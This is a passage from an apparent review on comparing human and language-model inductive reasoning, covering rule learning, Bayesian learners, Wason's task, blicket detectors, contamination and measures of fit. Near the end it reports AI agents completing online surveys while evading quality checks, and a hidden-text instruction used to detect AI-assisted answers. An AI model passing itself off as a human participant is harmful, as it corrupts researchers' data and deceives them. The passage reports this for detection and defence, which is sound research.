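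Their first experiment measured the accuracy of ten models. The table gives the percentage of correct labels over the last quarter of each list, by which point a learner has seen most of the evidence. The Bayesian model is the language-of-thought program with first-order concepts.

| Learner | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 |
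| Gemma 7B | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7 | 69.7 |
| Bayesian model | 99.4 | 88.1 |

GPT-4, Mixtral and Gemma, a small open model from Google, did at least as well as the average person on propositional rules. Gemma also came close to the average person on first-order rules. Gemma scored in the bottom quarter of human participants on 12.5 percent of the rules and GPT-4 on 17 percent, compared with about 18 percent for a randomly chosen person. These results support the success claim for these models on this task.

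The second experiment asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labeling each new set. Loo and colleagues turned the stated rules into code, checked them against the labels, and compared them with the Bayesian model's most probable rule at the same point. The table shows some of the rules at the end of the list, with the percentage of known labels each one gets right.

| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Bayesian model's rule |
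|---|---|---|
| circle or blue | blue, or a yellow or green circle (100%) | circle or blue (100%) |
| blue or small | small triangle or rectangle (70%) | blue or small (100%) |
| circle or blue, but not both | large green or medium yellow circle (71%) | circle if and only if yellow or green (100%) |
| same color as another object | large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that isn't green (39%) | same color as an object of another size or shape (100%) |

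GPT-4's rules tended to be strings of descriptions of the objects that had been wudsy, while the Bayesian model found shorter rules. By the end of the list, GPT-4's rule was equivalent to the true one for 44 percent of propositional rules, compared with 82 percent for the Bayesian model. For first-order rules, the figures were zero and 23 percent, and none of GPT-4's final rules mentioned the other objects in the set. We can't tell which was more like people, because the 2016 participants described their rules too vaguely to compare. Loo and colleagues say people might also patch their rules to cover new examples instead of searching for a short one.

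GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule about 96 percent of the time. Loo and colleagues conclude that both probably come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it may have followed what it had just written. It was also less accurate when it had to state a rule (93.4 percent on propositional rules) than when it only labeled (98.7 percent), which suggests that it doesn't ordinarily label by such a rule. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student project at Brown University, reports preliminary tests in which a small Llama model labeled first and then stated its rule. When the researchers replaced the model's label with the opposite one before it stated the rule, the rule changed about 90 percent of the time. At least in that model, the stated rule seems to depend partly on the label.

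In their third experiment, Loo and colleagues compared whole learning curves. For each object, they compared the proportion of people who called it wudsy with the probability the model gave to "True". They measured fit with R², the squared correlation between the two, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's answers account for. Since the Bayesian model's settings had been fitted to people, they also fine-tuned Gemma on human answers, adjusting about 2 percent of its weights, and then tested it on lists not used in the fine-tuning.

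Gemma tuned on people's answers, mistakes included, explained 84.8 percent of the variation in human answers, significantly more than the Bayesian model did. A second copy, tuned on the correct labels instead, reached an accuracy of 92.7 percent but explained only 57.6 percent of the variation. When the human-tuned Gemma learned a rule, its learning curve usually rose and dipped where the human curve did. The Bayesian model learned more rules, including some that most people never learned, but its curves often differed from the human ones. It fitted the human answers much better than Gemma on a minority of rules. For instance, both people and the Bayesian model learned "same color as another object", while the human-tuned Gemma stayed near chance throughout.

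Tuning had covered all 112 rules, though with other examples, so a tuned model might have memorized something about each. The fourth experiment therefore left 20 rules out of the tuning. On those 20, Gemma fitted people's responses as well as a version tuned on all the rules did. But the 20 shared concepts with the other 92. For example, a model tuned on "circle or blue, but not both" has already been trained on the parts of "circle or not blue, but not both". Loo and colleagues also tried two rules built on a new concept, whether an object has the majority or the minority color in its set. On these, the tuned Gemma behaved almost exactly like the untuned one. When they added the minority rule to the tuning, the fit on the majority rule rose only from 0 to 0.22. On this evidence, the generalization claim holds for new combinations of familiar concepts but not for new concepts.

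### A few hypotheses at a time

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, come to a different conclusion about language models. They find that models on their own do not reproduce human behavior, and that they do so much better as one part of a Bayesian learner. The Bayesian learner works through the examples in order:

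1. A language model, GPT-4, looks at the first example and proposes a handful of hypotheses. Each is a sentence in English with a short Python program that carries it out.
2. Each hypothesis gets a prior, which is higher for shorter descriptions, and a likelihood, which depends on how well its program matches the example. The likelihood allows for a small chance that an example is mislabeled.
3. When a new example arrives, GPT-4 sees it together with the current hypotheses and proposes revisions.
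4. The learner reweighs the hypotheses using all the examples so far.
5. It then resamples them, which means that it drops improbable hypotheses and makes extra copies of probable ones, and waits for the next example.

Statisticians call this procedure sequential Monte Carlo and the hypotheses particles. GPT-4 generates candidate rules, and the probability calculation determines how strongly to believe each one.

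In one test, Piriyakulkij and colleagues used 250 list functions, which are hidden procedures that turn one list of numbers into another. A procedure might reverse the list or remove every number above five. People see an input and try to predict the output, then see the right answer and go on to the next input. The best earlier model of this task searched through up to 500,000 programs for each new example. Their learner proposed five hypotheses and predicted far better which functions people find hard. On 70 of the 100 easier functions, it also matched the human learning curve more closely than either the program search or a version of the same learner that processed all the examples at once.

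Because the learner works through examples in order, it can also reproduce order effects, which Bayes' rule alone can't explain. People who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 tend to settle on "numbers around 30". If 31 comes second to last, they settle on "multiples of three" and disregard the 31. The Bayesian learner shows the same effect because a hypothesis it dropped early may be gone when later examples would support it. Giving people three numbers to memorize during the task made them hold on to their first impressions more. Cutting the learner's particles from 70 to 20 had the same effect on its answers.

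The third test was Zendo, a game in which players build scenes from colored blocks to discover a hidden rule such as "most of the blocks are red". The player sees one scene that follows the rule, builds seven more and learns whether each one follows it, and then judges eight test scenes, half of which follow the rule. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives detailed results. The R² values in the table below compare each player's average accuracies with people's. There are 20 averages because each of the ten rules has one for the test scenes that follow it and one for those that don't.

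| Player | Correct out of 8 | R² with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | |
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian learner with strict rules | 6.55 | 0.10 |
| Bayesian learner with fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 0.57 |

A fuzzy rule allows exceptions, so one surprising scene lowers its probability without ruling it out. The hidden rules have no exceptions, and a learner that treats them as strict scores much higher. People don't seem to assume that rules are strict, perhaps because few regularities outside the laboratory are. Fuzzy rules weren't enough on their own, since R² fell to 0.05 when the learner used them but processed all the scenes at once.

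As Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the Zendo learner more computing power, its fit to people first improved and then got worse. With very little computing power, the learner probably misses rules that most people would think of. As it considers more hypotheses, it comes closer to ideal Bayesian inference and stops making errors that people make because they consider only a few rules and drop some too soon. The decline in fit suggests that people fall short of the ideal, but inattention or forgetting could also explain why. The memory experiment with the number game is better evidence that people consider few hypotheses, because burdening people's memory changed their answers in the same way that removing hypotheses changed the learner's.

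### Why the two papers disagree

Loo and colleagues present a language model that fits people's answers better than a Bayesian model does, while Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that language models need a Bayesian procedure to fit them at all. Most of this conflict arises because only some of the models had learned from human answers. The 84.8 percent figure comes from a Gemma model tuned on human answers to the same task. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* reports an R² of only about 0.42 for untuned GPT-4 on the wudsy rules, and a better fit after adding Bayesian inference. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* repeated the comparison with newer Llama and Gemma models and found that none correlated highly with people unless tuned on their answers. So the two groups seem to agree about untuned models. Piriyakulkij and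 colleagues also fitted their learner to people, but mainly by adjusting its assumed rate of mislabeled examples, whereas tuning Gemma adjusted two percent of its weights, which is more than a hundred million numbers.

The tasks differ too. Three sizes, three colors and three shapes make only 27 kinds of object, so a learner can do fairly well by listing the kinds that have been wudsy so far. This doesn't work with list functions, where the learner has to produce a whole list it may never have seen. Zendo scenes also involve how blocks touch and stack, which a language model has to work out from a written description. Zendo players also gather their own evidence. A model that labels colored shapes as people do might therefore play Zendo quite differently from people.

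Prompting can also affect the results. Given the same lists of examples, GPT-4 was well below human accuracy on the wudsy task in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning* but close to it in Loo and colleagues' first experiment. Loo and colleagues suggest that the prompts differed or that OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies.

The measures of fit aren't comparable either. The R² of 0.848 comes from thousands of individual objects, and the 0.57 from 20 averages. In the 2024 Zendo paper, the best learner had an R² of 0.35 when predicting each human judgment separately. That is not necessarily a worse result than 0.848, because people may disagree more about Zendo scenes.

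Neither paper shows how current reasoning models behave. Piriyakulkij and colleagues deliberately left them out because, they argued, such models are trained to give a single right answer, whereas Bayesian inference needs many plausible ones. A more direct comparison would tune a language model on human Zendo games, run the sequential learner on the wudsy lists, and use the same measure for both.

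### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In Zendo, the scenes a player chooses to test are evidence of how the player reasons. A learner may have reached its final rule by luck or recalled it from training. Each test depends on what the learner believed at the time and which alternatives it considered plausible, so a dozen tests are much better evidence of how it reached its answer than the final rule alone.

The classic example is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fit the rule, and they wrote down why they had chosen it. Many people think of "numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. These triples all fit, because the rule is "any three increasing numbers". People who guess "up by two" can discover their mistake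 only by proposing a triple that doesn't go up by two, such as 1, 2, 10.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Wason's finding that only 6 of 29 people got the rule right the first time they announced one, though 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the other 23. Psychologists call the preference for tests that fit one's guess confirmation bias.

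The name can mislead, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "up by two", the triple 1, 5, 20 fits the guess but breaks the rule. Testing cases that fit a guess is therefore a sensible way to find out whether it is too broad. This strategy fails on Wason's problem because people usually guess too narrow a rule.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave versions of the task to eleven language models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. They used new rules because Wason's appears in many psychology texts. Each starting triple fitted four rules, such as "all prime numbers" and "contains a prime", and any of the four could be the target. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed a triple, and learned whether that triple followed the hidden rule. The researchers counted an episode as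 solved if any of the model's guesses was right.

All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that contradicted it. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and success from 6 percent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher ratios generally solved more problems. The Qwen models, which ran in both modes, break this pattern in an interesting way:

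| Model | Solved, reasoning off | Solved, reasoning on | Ratio, reasoning off | Ratio, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With reasoning on, all three models solved more problems but were less inclined to test against their own guess. Success rates alone therefore don't show whether reasoning improved their method of inquiry. Here it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same answers.

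Two remedies that psychologists had devised for people also helped the models. One is to tell the learner to pick a property of the last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. The other is to ask for two rules at once, one for triples called DAX and one for all the rest, called MED. The learner can then learn about MED from a test that would contradict a guess about DAX. With these prompts, the six reasoning models solved 56 percent of problems on average, up from 42 percent. Results were mixed for models without reasoning. Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen models on tests proposed under the first remedy. These models also improved on the blicket task described below, but less than they did with the instruction itself.

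The remedies' success fits the idea that models and people share a weakness, but the same remedies would help any learner whose tests are too much alike, whatever the reason. Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to some of the rules. If the hidden rule is "all prime numbers" and the model guesses "all positive", then testing 4, 6, 8 refutes the guess, but the test is counted as confirming in the ratio because the numbers fit the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this because most of their target rules are broad. They did not test people on the new rules, so their results show that models lean the same way as Wason's participants, but not that they do so to the same degree.

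### Blicket detectors

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector in 2000 to study children. The machine lights up when certain objects, which the experimenter calls blickets, are on it. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket turns the machine on. Under a conjunctive rule, all the blickets must be on it together. The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

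The possibilities are few enough to count, so researchers can calculate how good each test is. Suppose a learner knows that exactly two of four objects, A, B, C and D, are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes twelve hypotheses. Information gain measures how far a test narrows them down:

information gain = log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it)

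Putting A alone on the machine turns it on under only three of the twelve hypotheses, the disjunctive ones in which A is a blicket. It stays off under the other nine, so this test yields 0.81 bits of information on average. Putting A and B on together turns the machine on under six hypotheses and leaves it off under the other six, so either result yields 1 bit. Putting on all four objects yields no information, because the machine lights up under every hypothesis.

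Conjunctive rules are no harder than disjunctive ones for a learner who chooses tests well. Putting one blicket on an empty machine turns it on under a disjunctive rule, and taking one blicket off a full machine turns it off under a conjunctive rule. Each test of one rule has an opposite test that is equally informative about the other. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues confirmed this in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025) with a program that always took the most informative step and needed about as many steps for either rule. But someone who starts by trying single objects will get no response from a conjunctive machine with two blickets.

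Adults have particular trouble with conjunctive rules. In earlier experiments, participants saw evidence that a machine followed a conjunctive rule, then ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds tended to apply the conjunctive rule to the new objects, while adults defaulted to a disjunctive one. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated this with language models, and most of the models answered like the adults. The researchers suggest that the models learned the bias from text written by adults.

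GX-Chen and colleagues then let the models choose their own tests, with up to 32 steps to investigate four or eight objects. The models did worse on conjunctive rules than on disjunctive ones. To find out why, the researchers gave them the evidence that the ideal program had gathered, which was enough to answer every question. All the models improved on the conjunctive problems, so poor choices of evidence were part of the reason. Most still made mistakes, and GPT-4o still did worse on conjunctive rules, so it also had trouble drawing the right conclusion from the evidence. DeepSeek's reasoning model was close to perfect when given good evidence, but its own tests were at times less informative than random ones. Anyone who looked only at its final answers would have mistaken this weakness in choosing tests for poor causal inference.

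GX-Chen and colleagues also compared their models' exploration with data from *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), in which children chose their own tests on blicket machines. The children explored about as much under either rule, while the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner when the rule was disjunctive.

### Adults and models choosing their own tests

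The earlier adult experiments all used evidence that someone else had selected. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults run as many tests of their own as they wanted. Each had a machine and four objects, two of which were "nexioms" (blickets under a new name). Half faced a conjunctive rule and half a disjunctive one. Afterward they said which objects were nexioms and which of the two rules the machine followed. Another 102 adults each watched the tests and results of one participant from the first group.

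With a conjunctive rule, 69 percent of the active adults identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched. Both groups had the same evidence, so choosing the tests must have helped people use it. A third group of 102 people proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12 percent identified the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only when people see its result. Some people in the third group may also have been misled by results that didn't come from the tests they had proposed.

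Six models did the active version, with 24 trials for each rule. The table shows how often each learner got both the objects and the rule right, and how many tests it used on the conjunctive problems it solved.

| Learner | Conjunctive solved | Disjunctive solved | Tests per solved conjunctive problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active adults | 67% | 94% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% | 10.9 |
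| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% | 12.0 |

Every learner found conjunctive rules harder, so the models share this part of the human pattern. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, solved more conjunctive problems than the average adult and used slightly fewer tests on the ones it solved. Samiei and colleagues also compared models with six "top" human participants, whom they selected for answering everything correctly, so no model could have beaten their accuracy. They emphasize that even strong models fell short of this group, which also needed only 8.5 tests.

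Some adults may have failed because they stopped testing too early. Adults with a conjunctive rule ran 9.6 tests on average, and those who solved the problem ran 11.2. The ones who failed must therefore have stopped after about six, probably before they had enough evidence to identify the rule. Samiei and colleagues think conjunctive rules take more tests because a positive result leaves more explanations open. If A and B together turn the machine on, the cause might be A, B or both. This explanation applies to someone who starts with single objects and adds more, as the average adult did, moving gradually to pairs. Someone who started with a full machine and removed objects would have the same difficulty with disjunctive rules instead.

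A model can share people's difficulty with conjunctive causes but make different mistakes. When a model named the wrong objects, it usually had just one object wrong. This was less common among people, and 16 percent of the adults facing a conjunctive rule got both the objects and the rule wrong.

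## Giving people and models the same test

In 2022, a research team reported that people outperform language models at grammar in nested sentences. In "The dogs that the boy whom the teachers like feeds are hungry", for example, "are" has to agree with "dogs", even though "boy" and "teachers" come between them. The human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen then put a few worked examples in the models' prompts to stand in for the human training. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

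Worked examples could teach a model the answers, but training and feedback could have done the same for the human participants. In the original comparison, people and models had different preparation, so the scores alone could not separate its effect from any difference in grammatical ability. Similar errors can come from the answer format, how the problem is presented, memory of earlier trials, the model's settings, and using one model as a stand-in for many people.

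### Auxiliary task demands

Psychologists who study children use the term "auxiliary task demands" for obstacles in a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months can't talk yet, but they look toward an object when someone names it, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Reducing these demands is different from making the problem itself easier. Turning sums into stories adds reading to an arithmetic test but leaves the arithmetic unchanged, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic harder.

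Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, gave 13 open models more and less demanding tests of the same abilities. In the more demanding grammar test, the prompt showed two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct. In the less demanding test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, without asking it a question. For number puzzles, the model either wrote the missing digits or was scored on which answer from a fixed list it gave the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right digits a probability of 30 percent and a wrong answer that isn't on the list 40 percent. It will usually write a wrong answer, but it may still choose the right one from the list.

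Models generally scored higher on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically reliable for three of the four abilities, the exception being trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. One model, OLMo 7B, also showed its abilities earlier in training on the less demanding tests. A researcher who used only the demanding tests might therefore conclude that an ability first appears in large models even though smaller models already have it.

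Comparing probabilities isn't always better. Someone has to write the list of answers, and a poor list can give away the right one. Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so Hu and Frank could not test them. People also give ratings and choices, and to compare these with a model's probabilities, a researcher must assume that the two correspond. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call this assumption a linking hypothesis. They warn that a close fit under one linking hypothesis may disappear under another, and recommend trying several.

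The answer format can also create agreement or hide a result. Some models tend to say yes, and a model that always says yes agrees with people on every item they accept. A test of property induction therefore needs plenty of items that people reject. Refusals are harder to handle. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to divide points between its own group and another, a classic test of favoritism. The model refused in up to 24 percent of trials. Bose's software at first counted these refusals as unreadable answers because it looked for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. The refusal rate fell to 4 percent or less when the prompt gave the model a personality, so leaving out refusals would have meant comparing sets of answers that had been filtered differently.

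### Pictures, words and memory

Raven's Progressive Matrices are visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out how shapes change across a grid and picks the missing one. Shah and colleagues describe how researchers turned them into grids of digits for language models, with a number for each shape's type, size or color. Models then did about as well as people. But someone looking at the original pictures has to notice that size matters before working out how it changes. The digit version removes that first step, so the result is not a score on the visual test. Models also do much worse on ConceptARC puzzles when they are presented as images rather than text.

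The wudsy experiments have a milder form of this problem, because the models' written descriptions of the objects named the features that the rules are about.

People also carry one trial over into the next. In Han and colleagues' experiment, for example, mixing animals and vehicles may have hidden the diversity effect. A model that gets each question in a fresh prompt can't be affected by the mixture. If the prompt instead includes every earlier trial, the model has a complete record of what people may have to remember. This difference matters because burdening people's memory can change their conclusions, as the memory experiment with the number game showed.

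### Settings, and one model against many people

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent. At a temperature of 1, it says yes 70 percent of the time. At 0.5 it says yes 84 percent of the time, at 2 only 60 percent, and near 0 almost always. If people split 70 to 30, the same model can look like a perfect match or a poor one, depending on the temperature. Bose used only a temperature of 0.7 and lists this as a limitation.

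A model's answer can also depend on how much computation it is allowed. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it answers. In one test problem, someone made lamps out of glow sticks and jars but then needed bigger jars, and the model had to fill in which had been too large. With few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks". Anyone who had tested it only with few repetitions would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

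Even with sensible settings, a hundred answers from one model are not like answers from a hundred people. Bose found this when testing the false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. The test compares each participant's estimate with the actual share. For the model, the "others" were more samples from the same model, and nearly all of them agreed. Suppose 95 percent of the samples choose the same option and give 80 percent as the share of others who would choose it. That estimate is 15 points too low, the reverse of the human effect, although it might be reasonable for a human population. Every condition showed this reversal, by 4 to 19 points. Bose attributes the reversal to the method and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

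Surveys have the same problem. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that AI-generated respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. One remedy is to assign the model a different personality for each run, but the personality can hide the effect being tested. Bose tested whether a model is more likely to grant a request from someone who has done it a favor. The model always complied when given an agreeable personality and almost never did when given a disagreeable one, whether or not the person had done it a favor.

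Another remedy is to ask the model how people's answers would be distributed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this because repeated samples varied so little in *CogGym*, a project that puts 258 published experiments into a standard format for people and models. The method tests how well a model predicts people's answers, and those predictions may differ from the answers it gives as a participant.

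### Unfair standards and excessive credit

Millière and Rathkopf describe two mistakes that lead researchers to underrate models. The first, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of the ability. They argue that a model with the ability can still fail because of task demands, too little computation, or interference inside the network. For example, a small network trained on clock arithmetic had already formed a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier still interfered with its results on new problems.

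The second mistake is mechanistic chauvinism, or denying that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. A network that has only memorized a table of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table. But a network with a general method of addition can add, even if no person has ever added that way. A difference in method therefore doesn't count against the claim that a model can reason inductively (the success claim), though it does count against the claim that it reasons the way people do (the process claim).

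The opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, is to credit a model with human qualities on too little evidence. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers, wishing to avoid it, have become too ready to accept failures at face value. They are right that failures deserve the same scrutiny as successes. Lampinen's explanation of the models' failure was persuasive because the scores changed when he removed the obstacle. Successes need a comparable check, especially when the test is famous.

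### Published experiments in the training data

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about psychology, which can include the test being used or its results. This is called contamination, and it means that a model's human-like answer may be recalled from reports of what people did. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and found that they could recall the questions and scoring schemes of widely used questionnaires and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

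Bose designed an experiment to detect it, based on Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Asch's participants had to say which of three lines matched another, an easy task, after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. People go along with the group in roughly a third of such trials. Bose gave models a text version with the original lines and another with invented strings of symbols. Some prompts named the experiment and others called it a routine task. In some prompts, Bose also told the model to value group harmony. The table shows how often two models went along with the group.

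| Model | Prompt | Original lines | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Experiment not named | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Experiment named | 83% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Named, values harmony | 97% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Named, values harmony | 46% | 4% |

Llama's 46 percent no longer looks like a decent replication of Asch once the material changes. The gpt-oss model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, and it sometimes wrote the correct answer before overriding it. It may have been reproducing a famous result or responding to the word "conformity" in the prompt. Either way, naming the experiment can produce the effect under study.

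New material is the most obvious remedy, but it can change more than the model's familiarity with the test. The Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols even without a group to mislead them, so the two versions were not equally hard. The problem was more serious in the test of anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates toward it. On a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the estimate equals the arbitrary number), people score about 0.49, while gpt-oss scored 0 with familiar facts and about 0.95 with invented quantities. But the arbitrary number was the only information available about the invented quantities, so using it was arguably rational.

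New material also doesn't remove a model's general knowledge of an experiment. Jhaveri and colleagues tested models on new rules, but the models could still have learned from psychology textbooks to try triples that contradict their guesses.

An easier remedy is to change the wording. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), most models answered the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, inconsistently when it was moved to the sky. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that changing the form of benchmark questions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in law and ethics but by 2 in history. The subjects with large drops tended to have questions that were easier to find online, which supports memorization as the cause. A drop alone doesn't establish memorization, because the new wording may also be less clear.

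Researchers can also check whether a model has memorized test items by hiding part of a question and asking the model to supply it, or by asking where the material comes from. Wu and colleagues gave models the materials of published experiments and asked for the paper's title. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact title for 29 of 175 papers. It did not match the human answers significantly better or worse, in the statistical sense, when its guess was closer to the title. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can know an experiment's result without knowing the paper's title.

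### The people in the human sample

The human data can also be misleading, because people who take paid studies online do not represent humanity. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that the output of language models overrepresents the norms of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. If a study's participants come from the same societies, a model could match them well and still differ from most people.

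Participants also lose concentration. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik estimates that 5 to 10 percent of online data is junk, depending on the platform. Suppose 90 percent of participants answer yes-or-no questions with 95 percent accuracy and the rest guess. The group then scores 90.5 percent. A model that scores 95 percent looks better than people, even though it only matches the attentive ones.

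Excluding every participant who makes mistakes would introduce the opposite error. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Samiei and colleagues risk this by comparing models with six "top" participants.

A newer problem is that some "human" answers come from AI, which biases a comparison by making the human data look more like a model's. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that an AI agent could complete surveys and evade the usual quality checks. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, extended the warning to behavioral experiments and suspected bots in their own data because of odd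 response times. After a critic showed that such response times don't establish the presence of bots, they conceded the point in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but also showed on video that bots built by prompting alone could perform three typical online experiments.

Studies disagree about how often this happens. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents and detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of cases on Amazon's Mechanical Turk but in 1 percent or fewer everywhere else. Even the agents it detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. According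 to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the recruitment platform Prolific paid for this second study and built its detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector. Both studies found the highest rates on Mechanical Turk, so avoiding it is sensible whichever study is more accurate.

Participants who ask a chatbot for help pose a separate problem from agents that act alone. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 study submissions. Only 1 percent of submissions involved AI help, although 68 percent of these workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, had used such help at least once. Tasks that require writing seem more exposed. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy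 online work. Researchers should therefore take more care in induction studies that ask people to explain their rules than in those that collect ratings. Ratings are also at risk, since half of the assisted submissions Guntuku found involved answers in a restricted format.

Precautions help up to a point. In a pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. In the main study they blocked pasting and added an instruction to mention hazelnuts, in white text that people couldn't see. Only 4.7 percent tried to copy or paste, and 1.6 percent mentioned hazelnuts. But a few participants who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers. Another precaution is to show people the instructions as pictures or video, but this adds a new difference between the two tests if the model still reads them as text.

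Human answers from before chatbots existed avoid this problem, but the older a published experiment is, the more likely it is to be described in models' training data. A partial solution is to repeat some of the old experiments with new participants. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with 521 people, whose average answers agreed closely with the original ones.

### A checklist

- Give people and the model equivalent instructions, practice and feedback, and the same information in the same form where possible.
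- Decide what each can see or remember of earlier trials.
- Try more than one answer format, and count refusals separately.
- Report the model version, temperature, computation limit and number of samples, and don't treat repeated runs as separate participants.
- Leave the experiment's name out of the prompt, and repeat the test with new material of similar difficulty.
- Describe the human sample, set the rules for excluding people in advance, and check for AI-written answers.
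- When either side fails, remove the suspected obstacle and test again.

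## Measuring how closely the answers match

Once people and a model have answered the same questions under comparable conditions, a researcher must measure how closely their answers match. Different measures can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose people rate the strength of four arguments from 0 to 100, and their average ratings are 20, 40, 60 and 80. The table compares these with the ratings of four imaginary models.

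| Model | Ratings | R² with people | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 65, 70, 75 | 1.00 | 20 |
| B | 50, 50, 50, 50 | undefined | 20 |
| C | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 1.00 | 40 |
| D | 30, 25, 70, 75 | 0.79 | 10 |

### Correlation and average error

The correlation, *r*, measures how close the points come to a straight line when we plot one column against the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and R² is its square. Model A's ratings go up by 5 whenever people's go up by 20, so the points lie exactly on a line and R² is 1. The height and slope of the line don't affect R², so model A gets a perfect score even though it gives 60 to an argument that people rate at 20. Model C ranks the arguments in exactly the wrong order and also gets a perfect score, because squaring removes the minus sign. Reporting *r* would reveal model C's error but not model A's.

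Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the model's answer and people's. Model A's gaps are 40, 25, 10 and 5, which average 20. Unlike R², this measure is affected by the shift, but it can't distinguish model A from model B, which gives every argument the same rating. Model D has the smallest error of the four but a lower R² than A or C. Because the two measures can rank models differently, it is worth reporting both and plotting the points.

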